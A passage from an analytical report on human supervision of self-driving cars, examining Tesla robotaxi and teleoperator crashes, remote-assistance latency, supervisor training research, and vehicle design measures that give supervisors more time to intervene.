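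These cases also show why a crash should not be classified only by who was in control at the moment of impact. Waymo called its collision "manual", which was true but left out that the car had been driving itself moments before. In Tempe, the operator's steering disengaged the software 0.02 seconds before impact, so by a strict reading of the data that crash would also count as manual.

### Seventeen Tesla robotaxi crashes

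Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It moved its supervisors, whom it calls safety monitors, from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*. For almost a year, Tesla withheld the crash descriptions in its federal reports as confidential. It then released all 17 descriptions, covering crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. A monitor was aboard in every crash.

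*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) sorts the crashes into eight caused mainly by others, seven contacts made while the software was driving, and two that happened while a teleoperator was driving. The average speed was 5.9 mph. Most of the first group involved another road user hitting a stationary Tesla, which a monitor could hardly have prevented. A news site assigned these categories based on Tesla's own descriptions, not investigators' findings.

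The seven contacts under automation are the most relevant to supervision. All seven descriptions record that a monitor was present, but not what the monitor saw or did.

| What the car touched | Speed | What would help show whether the monitor failed |
|---|---|---|
| A dog that ran into a junction | 27 mph | Whether anyone could have done better, since the car had already slowed and steered away |
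| A trailer hitch sticking out into the street | 18 mph | Whether the monitor could see that the mirror wouldn't clear it |
| A kerb, after a puncture | 17 mph | Whether the monitor could have brought the car to a safer stop |
| A metal chain at a parking lot entrance | 6 mph | When the chain became visible |
| A parked tow truck | 4 mph | Whether the monitor could judge the gap on the far side of the car |
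| A kerb, while reversing | 2 mph | Whether the monitor could see the rear wheel's path |
| An electrical pole, while reversing | 1 mph | Whether the monitor was looking behind |

Lack of time probably doesn't explain the slowest contacts. At 2 mph, a car takes more than a second to travel a metre, so a monitor who saw the pole or kerb would probably have had time to act. The monitor may not have seen it, may have expected the car to stop, may have tried to intervene, or may have decided that touching a kerb didn't matter.

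The reports show that having a monitor aboard didn't prevent these contacts. They also suggest the software had trouble with small or unusual obstacles, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* argues. The consequences were mostly minor. Electrek lists two minor injuries, one of which required hospital treatment, but neither came from the seven contacts in the table.

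Even if all seven collisions were the monitors' mistakes, they wouldn't show the probability that a monitor misses a failure, because the crash reports leave out the failures that monitors caught. The 17 reports would be the same whether monitors had prevented seven other collisions and missed half of the failures, or prevented 693 and missed 1%.

### Do later figures settle it?

Comparing crashes with and without monitors in more recent data is misleading. Tesla began removing monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in federal data from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without.

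The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, with roughly one crash every 83,000 miles. For the earlier period with monitors, Fortune (2026) estimated one crash every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. At face value, the cars crashed less often without monitors.

That doesn't show that monitors made the cars more dangerous, because the software changed over this period and Tesla may have removed monitors first where the software was working best. Both mileage figures are approximate, and both crash counts include collisions that nobody in the Tesla could have prevented. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) reports two crashes from mid-June to mid-July, both caused by other drivers while the Tesla was stationary.

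The latest figures have the same problem. Tesla's Cybercab, a newer robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver. Four others happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less. The difference in speed could explain the injuries regardless of what the test drivers did.

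### Why are successful saves missing?

US federal rules require companies to report crashes, but when a supervisor brakes in time to prevent one, no report is required. Electrek notes that Tesla's monitors have prevented an unknown number of crashes. Companies also have a commercial reason not to volunteer records of these interventions. Tesla argued that publishing its crash data would cause financial harm because competitors could use it to judge the company's progress. A list of prevented crashes could reveal even more, since the software failed in each case.

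Counting the crashes that takeovers prevented is difficult, even for a company that wants to do it, because it requires judging what would have happened without each takeover. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reports that Waymo simulates this after every takeover. Waymo could therefore estimate how often its drivers prevented a crash, intervened unnecessarily or made things worse, but one simulation that favours the software doesn't show which of these is most common.

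Uber asked its operators to judge this themselves. After a takeover, the tablet displayed two icons for 10 seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for a non-urgent intervention. This was better than recording every takeover the same way, but it relied on a quick opinion from someone who had just taken control of the car.

Disengagement records include takeovers that ended well, so they could fill part of the gap. Reaction times from early test fleets averaged about a second overall, which looks reassuring, but they leave out anyone who never reacted.

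The Tempe drive shows how much an average like Google's can hide. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. Her response time in the crash itself was about 1 second measured from when she looked up, 3.9 seconds from when the car left the bend, and 5.6 seconds from when the radar detected the pedestrian. Adding a 5.6-second response to the 272 in Google's average would raise it only from 0.84 to 0.86 seconds, and a very quick takeover would lower the average even if it led to a collision.

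### Is the risk tolerable?

The case for safety drivers starts with how much testing companies have done. Waymo's test programme had covered more than 10 million miles by November 2018. Krikorian reports no injuries in Uber's early pilot programmes during his two years in charge. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. If supervisors had routinely missed dangerous failures, the record would probably have been much worse, unless such failures were very rare.

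Brad Templeton, who writes about the technology, defended testing self-driving cars on public roads with safety drivers in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, written after the Tempe crash. He accepts that testing puts the public at risk and asks whether society should tolerate that risk. He mainly compares test cars to learner drivers, who also practise on public roads under supervision, sometimes with an instructor who has a second brake pedal. A fault found in one test car can lead to improvements in the whole fleet, whereas a lesson improves only one learner.

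Templeton proposes judging the car and its supervisor as a team. If together they crash no more often than an ordinary driver, he argues, testing adds no more danger than pizza delivery. He roughly estimates that ordinary drivers have one injury crash every 2 million miles and one death every 80 million. Over 10 million miles, they would have about five injury crashes and most likely no deaths, so driving that far without a death would not be strong evidence that a test fleet is safe.

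Templeton's standard can be used to estimate how good a supervisor would need to be. He cites reports that Uber's cars needed help about once every 13 miles, while Google's needed it about once every 80,000. Suppose that one in 100 missed failures would injure someone. To match ordinary drivers, Uber's supervisors could miss no more than about one failure in 1,500. Google's supervisors could miss every failure, and there would still be only one injury crash every 8 million miles. If the true share of missed failures that injure someone were higher, both companies would need better supervision.

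Templeton expects the car's errors and the supervisor's errors to be reasonably independent. He suggests that supervisors may even be more careful in complicated traffic, where the software is most likely to make errors. But he also acknowledges a possible "valley of danger", similar to Koopman and Osyk's valley of degraded supervision. He recommends monitoring supervisors' gaze and putting two people in the car.

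The Tempe crash is evidence against treating software and operator errors as independent. The software withheld braking so that the operator could act, while the operator was relying on the software to drive. Uber had also removed the second person from the car and reviewed little of the camera footage, so the crash is better evidence against supervision without those safeguards than against the kind Templeton defends.

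## Does a passenger seat or a remote desk make intervention harder?

A supervisor in the passenger seat has no steering wheel or pedals. A supervisor at a remote desk has less time, a narrower view and no feeling of the car's motion. In either position, a supervisor can fail to prevent a crash that someone in the driver's seat could have prevented. There is little data on how often this happens. The best road data come from trainee remote drivers in Las Vegas, who were steering the car themselves instead of supervising software.

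### What each position allows

| Position | What the person can see and feel | What they can do | What they can't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | The road, the mirrors, the car's motion and the wheel turning | Steer, brake, accelerate or switch the software off | Faults that need a correction faster than people can respond, as in example (b) |
| Passenger seat with a stop control | The road ahead and the car's motion, but less along the driver's side | Stop the car or make it pull over | Anything that needs steering or acceleration |
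| Following vehicle | The back of the test vehicle and the traffic around it | Whatever the radio link allows, such as a stop command | Hazards hidden in front of the test vehicle, and any failure while the link is down |
| Remote desk | Camera pictures and perhaps sound, both slightly late | Anything from a stop command to full steering and braking | Failures that leave less time than the person and the link need, and any failure while the link is down |

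When a cargo vehicle has no room for a person, developers sometimes supervise it from a following vehicle. At 40 mph, a two-second gap puts the following vehicle 36 metres behind. In example (a), the obstacle would then be about 89 metres from the supervisor, and the test vehicle would probably hide it. If the supervisor is also driving, making the test vehicle brake hard creates a hazard in their own path.

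### Tesla's passenger-seat monitors

When Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, the monitor in the passenger seat kept a finger ready to press a stop button, according to Electrek. Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* describes on-screen buttons for pulling over and for stopping in the lane. In the first intervention that Teslarati saw on video, the monitor pressed "Stop in Lane" while a delivery truck was parking in front of the robotaxi.

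Stopping was a suitable response to the truck, and a finger resting on a button can act sooner than a foot that has to find a pedal. But the result depends on how hard the car brakes after the press, as example (a) shows.

| Braking after the press | Distance to stop from 40 mph | Time left to press the button |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² (hard) | 23 m | 1.7 s |
| 5 m/s² (firm) | 32 m | 1.2 s |
| 3 m/s² (gentle) | 53 m | Almost none |

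If the button triggers a gentle stop, even a monitor with perfect attention would be too late.

Some failures need an action other than stopping. Fortune (2025) describes a video from the first day in which a robotaxi hesitated at a junction and entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Stopping there would have left the car facing that traffic. In another video, a robotaxi braked hard after passing parked police vehicles that weren't in its way. A monitor with only a stop control can't cancel unnecessary braking, whereas a supervisor in the driver's seat could press the accelerator. Stopping also wouldn't return the car in example (b) to its lane.

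A monitor who has stopped the car may still have to move it. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes a ride on which the monitor got out in the middle of the road, moved to the driver's seat and made a left turn that the software couldn't manage. Traffic was light, but changing seats briefly exposed the monitor to it.

Electrek argues that Tesla chose the passenger seat purely for appearances and that the choice reduced safety, but concedes that the extra risk was small while the cars kept to slower city streets. Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat when it added highway trips on 1 September 2025. This was sensible because a car that stops in a highway lane may be hit from behind.

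Tesla began removing monitors from some cars on 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead, but monitors were still aboard in crashes as late as March. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them. Tesla's newer Cybercab has an emergency button that lets passengers request an immediate pull-over and connects them to support, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*. The button doesn't make passengers supervisors, because they aren't expected to watch the road.

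### Why a remote supervisor has less time

A remote supervisor sees the road through the car's cameras, which send pictures to the desk over a data link. The supervisor's command must then travel back to the car over the same link.

In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about the remote staff who help their vehicles. The table shows how far a car travels at 40 mph during the one-way delays given in his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

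| Company and type of figure | One-way delay | Distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100 to 140 ms | 1.8 to 2.5 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US, median | 150 ms | 2.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.6 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad, median | 250 ms | 4.5 m |
| Motional, from car to desk | 300 ms | 5.4 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 6.0 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 8.9 m |

These companies' remote staff mainly give advice, so their links may not need to be fast. Tesla, whose staff may drive remotely, gave no figures. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but doesn't say whether that delay is one-way or round-trip.

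A link like Motional's takes 300 milliseconds to deliver the picture and 80 to return a command. If someone supervised the car in example (a) over such a link, the car would travel 6.8 metres during the 0.38-second delay. A supervisor who responds in 1.5 seconds would stop 4 metres short of the obstacle from the driver's seat, but would hit it at about 14 mph from the remote desk. In example (b), the correction must take effect within 0.67 seconds, so the remote supervisor would have 0.29 seconds to notice the fault and turn the wheel.

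Delay also makes steering less accurate. Someone who turns a remote wheel sees no effect for 0.38 seconds and may keep turning it, so that the car has already been steered too far when the video first shows it responding.

### What the cameras leave out

*All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) lists things a remote driver may lack, including the direction of sounds, the feeling of bumps and shakes, and a clear picture at night. A supervisor in the car might feel a burst tyre or a sideways pull before seeing its effect on the car's path, while a remote supervisor has to infer both from delayed video.

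A better desk can replace some of what a person in the car sees, hears and feels. Vay, a company that delivers rental cars by remote driving, gives its drivers three screens, a real steering wheel and pedals, and road noise through headphones. The screens also show the car's planned path, its acceleration and the current delay. Cameras can show areas that someone in the car can't see, such as the ground behind the bumper. But reading an acceleration figure takes more attention than feeling the car accelerate.

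Remote supervisors also face no physical danger. Chu and colleagues suggested that such danger helped keep the safety drivers they interviewed alert.

If the connection fails, a remote supervisor can do nothing. Using two mobile networks gives limited protection, because both may depend on the same mast or cable. Several companies told the senator's office that their vehicles are often designed to enter a safe state, typically by pulling over, when they can't reach remote staff in time. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, gives pulling off the freeway as an example.

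Pulling over when the connection is lost works if the vehicle can still drive safely to the roadside. A car that has failed to detect an obstacle may still detect a lost connection, but it could hit the obstacle while pulling over. A company that relies on remote supervision therefore has to show that a silent failure and a lost connection are very unlikely to happen at the same time.

### How trainee remote drivers did on public roads

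In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 of Vay's remote drivers during their training in Las Vegas. The drivers, who had all completed a standard course, drove 14,292 kilometres on public roads with speed limits up to 35 mph, in daylight and without rain. A safety driver in the car could take over by pressing a pedal or moving the steering wheel.

The safety drivers intervened 183 times because of a mistake by the remote driver, or about once every 78 kilometres.

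| Reason for the intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Remote driver reacted too late to another road user or an object | 69 |
| Car was leaving its lane | 41 |
| Remote driver braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 |
| Traffic light turned red as the car approached | 14 |
| Other driving errors | 24 |

The clearest evidence of the desk's effect is late braking for signs and lights, which led to 35 interventions. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience accounted for 27 of them. In 25 of those 27, the driver had seen the sign or light and called it out but braked inadequately. Hans and Adamy suggest that the missing physical feedback may be responsible, since drivers had to judge their braking from screens.

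Drivers improved quickly, with most of the overall improvement in the first 400 kilometres. During drivers' first 200 kilometres, late reactions to road users and objects led to an intervention about once every 84 kilometres. Between 500 and 800 kilometres, this happened about once every 930 kilometres.

Of the interventions for road users and objects, 61% happened below 6 mph and two-thirds happened at junctions. This doesn't prove that slow driving is riskier when supervised from a desk, because the cars spent much of their time at low speed, averaging only about 14 mph.

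Safety drivers made the 183 interventions as a precaution, and Hans and Adamy can't tell how many of the situations would have become dangerous. The count excludes interventions for technical failures, such as a lost or slow connection, and for other people's mistakes. The same people did not drive the route from inside the car for comparison.

The result is probably optimistic for remote supervision, because these drivers were in control throughout and knew what the car was doing. A remote supervisor would first have to notice a software failure, then do the same unfamiliar steering and braking with less time. Vay's car also had a safety driver as a backup, which a remote supervisor of an empty car doesn't have.

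### Tesla's five teleoperator crashes

A teleoperator drives a vehicle remotely over a data link. In a March 2026 letter quoted by TechSpot, Tesla wrote that its remote staff may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and Tesla limits them to 10 mph if the automated system grants them control.

By late November 2026, federal data contained five crashes in which a Tesla teleoperator was driving (Electrek, *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*; Lambert, 2026, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*).

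| Date and place | Why the teleoperator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car wouldn't move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The monitor asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped in a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
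| August 2026, Austin | Not stated; the car was in a narrow alley | A dumpster | About 1 mph |

In four of the five crashes, the teleoperator was helping a car that had stopped or couldn't continue. The fifth also happened at walking pace. None was a failed response to an emergency, but they show that driving from a desk is difficult even when the teleoperator has time to look first.

Delay probably explains little of this. At 1 mph, a car moves only 13 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. Judging the gap beside the car or spotting a stump in grass depends more on the view than on delay. In the first two crashes, a safety monitor aboard the car also had a stop control but didn't prevent the crash.

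Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports don't include the takeovers that went well. All seven companies also refused to tell the senator's office how often their remote staff help, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often its teleoperators crash. Motorhead found no case of a teleoperator driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, but Waymo's policy is not to drive its cars remotely.

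In Waymo's one limited exception, a specially trained employee can prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Electrek quotes the company as saying that nobody has used this function outside training.

### Are remote assistants only giving advice?

Waymo's remote staff differ from Tesla's teleoperators because they answer queries from the car's software and don't steer or brake. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the software can use or reject their advice. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

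Koopman objects that a wrong answer can cause a crash, and describes a real case in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. In January 2024, a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car, though no injuries were reported.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 counts against the companies' reply that their software would refuse dangerous advice. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

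Nobody was hurt, five other vehicles also passed the bus, and the NTSB's account is preliminary. But the software had stopped for the bus and then accepted a plainly wrong answer from the remote assistant. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) uses the case to support the rule that an assistant who affects what the car does has a role in safety.

Koopman's argument is stronger. Waymo is right that its assistants don't perform the continuous task of driving, even when they answer wrongly, but it can't treat their errors as harmless. The car was stationary when it sent the request, so a slow reaction wasn't the problem. Training, a clearer picture or a second opinion might have helped more than a faster connection.

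A remote assistant still can't replace a supervisor, because in a silent failure the car sends no request for help. Even when it does send one, Koopman expects a person to need perhaps 45 seconds or a minute to understand a chaotic scene. That is an expert estimate rather than a measurement, but it is far longer than the time available in either example.

### What changes when one person watches several vehicles?

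A supervisor with several vehicles has to divide their attention before anything goes wrong. Suppose one person watches 10 cars on separate screens, looking at each for a second in turn. If an obstacle appears in front of one car, as in example (a), the supervisor will already be looking at that car's screen, or will get to it within 1.7 seconds, in only 27% of cases. Their response and the link's delay would then take up part of the remaining time.

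A comment on Koopman's essay repeats a webinar attendee's claim that Chinese robotaxi companies have more than 10 vehicles per remote supervisor. This is hearsay, and it doesn't establish whether those supervisors watch continuously or mostly wait for requests. One person can cover several vehicles much more easily when mostly waiting for requests.

Cars can also share remote supervisors if the company knows in advance when each car will need watching. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) simulated a day of traffic at 1,097 motorway merge points in southern California. A remote supervisor watched a car only while it was merging and another vehicle could reach the same point. This needed over 99% fewer supervisors than putting one in every car.

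Sometimes a car would need a supervisor when all of them were busy. If *k* is the number of supervisors and *a* is the average number of cars needing one at any moment, the share of merges that would go unsupervised is

*P* = (*a*^*k*/*k*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^*k*/*k*!)

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 48 risky merges an hour, each needing 30 seconds of supervision, so *a* is 0.4. One supervisor would leave 29% of merges unsupervised, despite being idle most of the time. Two would leave 5.4%. If two such fleets with two supervisors each pooled their staff, the four supervisors would leave 0.8%, with the same number of people per car. Hickert and colleagues also found that pooling supervisors across larger regions reduced the number needed.

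These figures measure whether a supervisor is free, not whether they would notice a failure and correct it in time. The simulation assumes that the cars can handle basic driving, such as keeping in lane, without supervision. A company can't schedule a supervisor to be watching when a car fails unexpectedly on an ordinary stretch of road, as it can for a merge.

The formula also assumes that cars need help independently of one another. That would be false if a power cut darkened traffic lights across a city, because many cars could need help at once. Koopman warns that dozens or hundreds of robotaxis waiting for an answer could block the roads that emergency vehicles need.

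## How much can training and vehicle design help?

Training can teach supervisors which failures to expect and how to correct them, but nobody appears to have published a trial showing that it prevents crashes. Experiments suggest that airline pilots perform practised responses less well when a failure is unannounced. The case for changing the vehicle is clearer, because lowering its speed or limiting how sharply a fault can steer it gives any supervisor more time to respond. But few design measures are supported by crash data, and most of the tests involved ordinary drivers rather than safety supervisors.

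### What supervisors learn before testing on the road

The main American guidance is SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing*, usually called J3018. The December 2020 edition is still current. It applies only to supervisors inside the vehicle, so companies can't rely on it for remote supervisors.

In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), Koopman lists the guidance's topics, including training, workload, test routes, pre-trip checks, driver monitoring and debriefing. SAE International (2020) also advises pairing novices with experienced testers so that the novices learn how to react in various situations.

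In a voluntary practice for test drivers, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), an industry group, recommends hiring people with at least three years' driving experience and no serious violations in the past three years. It advises interviewers to look for people who like new technology but expect it to fail. Training then proceeds in stages.

| Stage | What the trainee does |
|---|---|
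| Manual driving | Learns about stopping distances, evasive manoeuvres and defensive driving, then takes a written and a practical test |
| Classroom | Learns what each sensor does badly and how to tell whether the automation is on |
| Scripted track exercises | Experiences how the car behaves in staged situations with known outcomes |
| Fault injection on a closed course | Takes over when trainers cause a failure or create a situation the software can't handle |
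| Supervised road driving | Rides along or works as the second crew member, then supervises while an experienced tester checks |

Before trips, managers should brief the crew on software changes and known limitations. This could help supervisors notice failures, as a similar advance warning did in Bowden and colleagues' experiment.

AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early testing, so that the supervisor can concentrate on safety. But if Koopman and Osyk are right about the valley of degraded supervision, supervisors may need a second person more in later testing, when failures are rare. AVSC recognises that supervisors must then stay vigilant for longer, and suggests that monitoring them may become more important. According to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, SAE notes that early prototypes and more advanced vehicles require different skills.

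AVSC requires trainees to pass tests but doesn't set a minimum number of practice failures or a maximum response time. Koopman similarly criticizes J3018 for seeming to assume that training will make testing safe and for containing little on measuring whether supervisors reduce the risk. AVSC reports that in 2021 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Argo AI's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. An audit of procedures can show that a company trains its supervisors as promised, but not that they catch more failures as a result.

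California requires some of these practices. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules the state adopted in April 2026, the company itself certifies that each test driver is competent, and any test driver required by the permit must sit in the driver's seat. Before using public roads, the company must test the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble them. It must also notify the department of changes to its training programme. As of March 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program* required companies to submit a course outline and teach drivers about the technology they would be testing.

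Companies must also start with a safety driver and complete 50,000 miles of testing, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, before testing without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This mileage doesn't measure how many failures the supervisors caught. The department is phasing in some of the new rules. The Teamsters union has sued over the rules that allow driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

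The operator in the Tempe crash had already completed training, and Uber's changes afterward went beyond training. Uber put a second person back in each car and added cameras that detected inattention in real time. It also removed the software's one-second pause before emergency braking and left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. Because Uber made all these changes together, its later record can't show which of them helped.

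### When nobody announces the drill

If a trainer warns a supervisor that the car will fail to brake somewhere on the next lap, the supervisor can hover a foot over the pedal and brake almost at once. This shows that the supervisor can brake quickly, but not that they would notice the same failure without a warning or know whether to brake or steer.

In 2013, Casner and colleagues tested how well pilots' trained responses carry over to unexpected events. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each emergency both in its familiar training form and unexpectedly. They responded appropriately and in much the same way to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

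These pilots regularly practised the emergencies, so lack of training is an unlikely explanation. Casner and colleagues concluded that predictable drills give pilots plenty of practice at responding but little at recognising a problem and choosing what to do. Landman and colleagues found a similar gap between expected and surprise events in their stall experiment.

Landman and colleagues tested a possible remedy in an experiment published in 2018. Twenty pilots practised handling faults that made a simulated aircraft difficult to control, ten in a predictable way and ten in unpredictable, more varied scenarios. The second group did better in a later surprise scenario. With so few pilots and no test months later, the experiment doesn't show precisely how large the benefit is or how long it lasts.

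No equivalent trial with safety supervisors seems to exist. The closest comparison among drivers is a test-track study by Victor and colleagues. Drivers given half an hour of training crashed about as often as those who had only read a manual, though the groups were small. The trained drivers had watched a failure on video but had not practised noticing one themselves.

Vay's trainee remote drivers improved considerably over their first few hundred kilometres. But they got constant practice because they were steering and braking throughout, while a supervisor of mature self-driving software gets very little practice at either.

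To apply the pilot research, a company could vary the type and timing of training faults and include long stretches without any. It could also include cases where the car brakes late but correctly, so that trainees don't learn to intervene every time. AVSC already recommends random, frequent exercises to test trainees' attention. But it also says companies should never inject faults on public roads, so trainees will usually know they are somewhere a fault is likely.

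Victor and colleagues' experiment shows that a failure on a closed course can still surprise people if the car first drives well for long enough. But training 50 supervisors this way, with ten surprise failures each and half an hour of normal driving before each failure, would take 250 hours on the track. Later failures would also surprise them less than the first.

No one knows how quickly supervisors lose these skills. AVSC recommends refresher training in skills that supervisors rarely use on the road, and retraining after a long absence, but gives no interval for either. A supervisor whose car goes years without a failure would have to get almost all their practice from training.

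### What can design do at each step?

Design measures can help a supervisor notice a failure, give them more time, or prevent the crash without them.

| Measure | How it could help | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention monitoring | Keeps the supervisor looking at the road | Fewer long glances away; no clear reduction in crashes |
| Earlier warnings | Tell the supervisor to act | No crashes in track tests with an early request |
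| Displays of what the car detects and plans | Reveal the failure sooner | Better ratings; no significant direct effect on takeovers |
| Independent emergency braking | Acts without the supervisor | Fewer collisions in simulations of the Tempe crash |
| Limits on sudden steering | Give more time to correct a fault | Calculation only |
| Lower speed | Gives more time and makes impacts less severe | Mainly calculation; less drift from the lane centre in one simulator study |

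#### Attention monitoring and warnings

AVSC recommends that companies monitor and record supervisors' state. Depending on the vehicle, the monitoring system should give immediate warnings about alertness, gaze, head position and whether the hands are near the wheel. If it doesn't, the company should review the recordings periodically. Such reviews could reveal a habit like the Tempe operator's phone use, but they can't help during a failure.

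Koopman's proposed attention management would go further by also slowing or stopping the car when the supervisor is inattentive. A warning alone may come too late, since people who have mentally tuned out may need tens of seconds to understand the situation. Some drivers have also fooled cameras by wearing sunglasses or holding a phone above the steering wheel. A supervisor's mind can still wander even if the company forbids both, and nearly all the test-track drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road.

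The evidence for early warnings is stronger, since nobody crashed in Pipkorn's track experiment with takeover requests. Some drivers crashed without a request, but that was in a separate experiment, so the warning may not explain the whole difference.

A car can warn its supervisor only if it detects that it needs help. Koopman therefore proposes that cars detect when they leave the conditions they can handle. For example, a car could detect fog and begin an orderly handover, so the supervisor wouldn't have to judge when haze had become too thick. This would turn some silent failures into failures with a warning, but it wouldn't help if the software missed a pedestrian.

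#### Displays of what the car detects and plans

A display could show the supervisor what the software will do, so they wouldn't have to guess. In example (a), a supervisor who expects the car to brake normally may take 1.2 seconds to realise that it hasn't. If the display immediately showed that the car's planned path went through the obstacle, the supervisor could start responding during those 1.2 seconds.

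Wang and colleagues tested this idea with their 48 drivers in a simulator. One display drew coloured boxes around objects the car had detected. Another showed the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds and the distance it needed to stop. A third combined the two, and a comparison group had no display. During a silent failure, the hazard might have no box around it, or the planned path might run into it.

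Drivers who saw the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display (ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7). They also rated it higher than drivers who saw the combined display, perhaps because too much information was distracting. The planned path instead raised trust, by about 16 points alone and 21 points with the boxes (scores ranged from 0 to 91).

It is much less clear whether the displays improved safety. Display type had no significant direct effect on whether or how early drivers took over. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect link. Drivers with displays reported better awareness, and drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over.

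That link doesn't prove that the displays caused more takeovers. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had noticed the hazard and acted had good reason to rate themselves higher. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

The researchers counted a takeover as successful if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake past 10% of its travel in time, even if that wouldn't have prevented a crash. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event. By this measure, drivers succeeded in 186 of the 218 events in the results, although 48 drivers facing six failures each would have produced 288 events.

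Drivers took control an average of 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. If that average counts the 32 events without a takeover as zero, the average for the other events is about 1.3 seconds. A car at 40 mph covers 23 metres in 1.3 seconds, which is just enough distance to stop under hard braking. A driver who took control any later at that speed would have had to steer to avoid the crash.

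Lighting and visibility had clearer effects than the displays. At night, the odds of a takeover were about one-fifteenth of the daytime odds, and drivers acted 0.59 seconds later. They also acted about a second later for hidden hazards than for visible ones. The paper's discussion describes drivers as more aware at night, but its results show lower awareness ratings then. A company could therefore gain more by testing in daylight than by adding a display, though it would eventually have to test at night too.

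Raising trust may even be harmful. All the test-track drivers who hit the object said they had trusted the car highly, and a display that makes the software look competent could encourage the same mistake. Still, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved responses to silent failures. Supervisors could also practise looking for missing boxes, which ordinary drivers rarely do. The idea is worth testing in a trial that lets the car continue until it stops or hits something.

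#### Emergency braking, steering limits and speed

Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest that emergency braking can prevent a crash even when the supervisor doesn't respond. But the simulations assumed perfect sensors, and in Li and colleagues' track tests, production cars often failed to recognise an obstacle.

The braking system also needs to fail independently of both the automation and the supervisor. A supervisor who misses 10% of failures and a braking system that misses half would together miss 5% if their errors were independent. But a person in dark clothing may be hard for both to detect, so together they could miss up to 10%.

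Limiting how sharply the software can steer would make example (b) more manageable. Suppose a fault pushes the car sideways with acceleration *a* and the supervisor corrects it with acceleration *c*. If the car has distance *d* to spare, the correction must take effect within

*T* = √(2*d* / [*a*(1 + *a*/*c*)])

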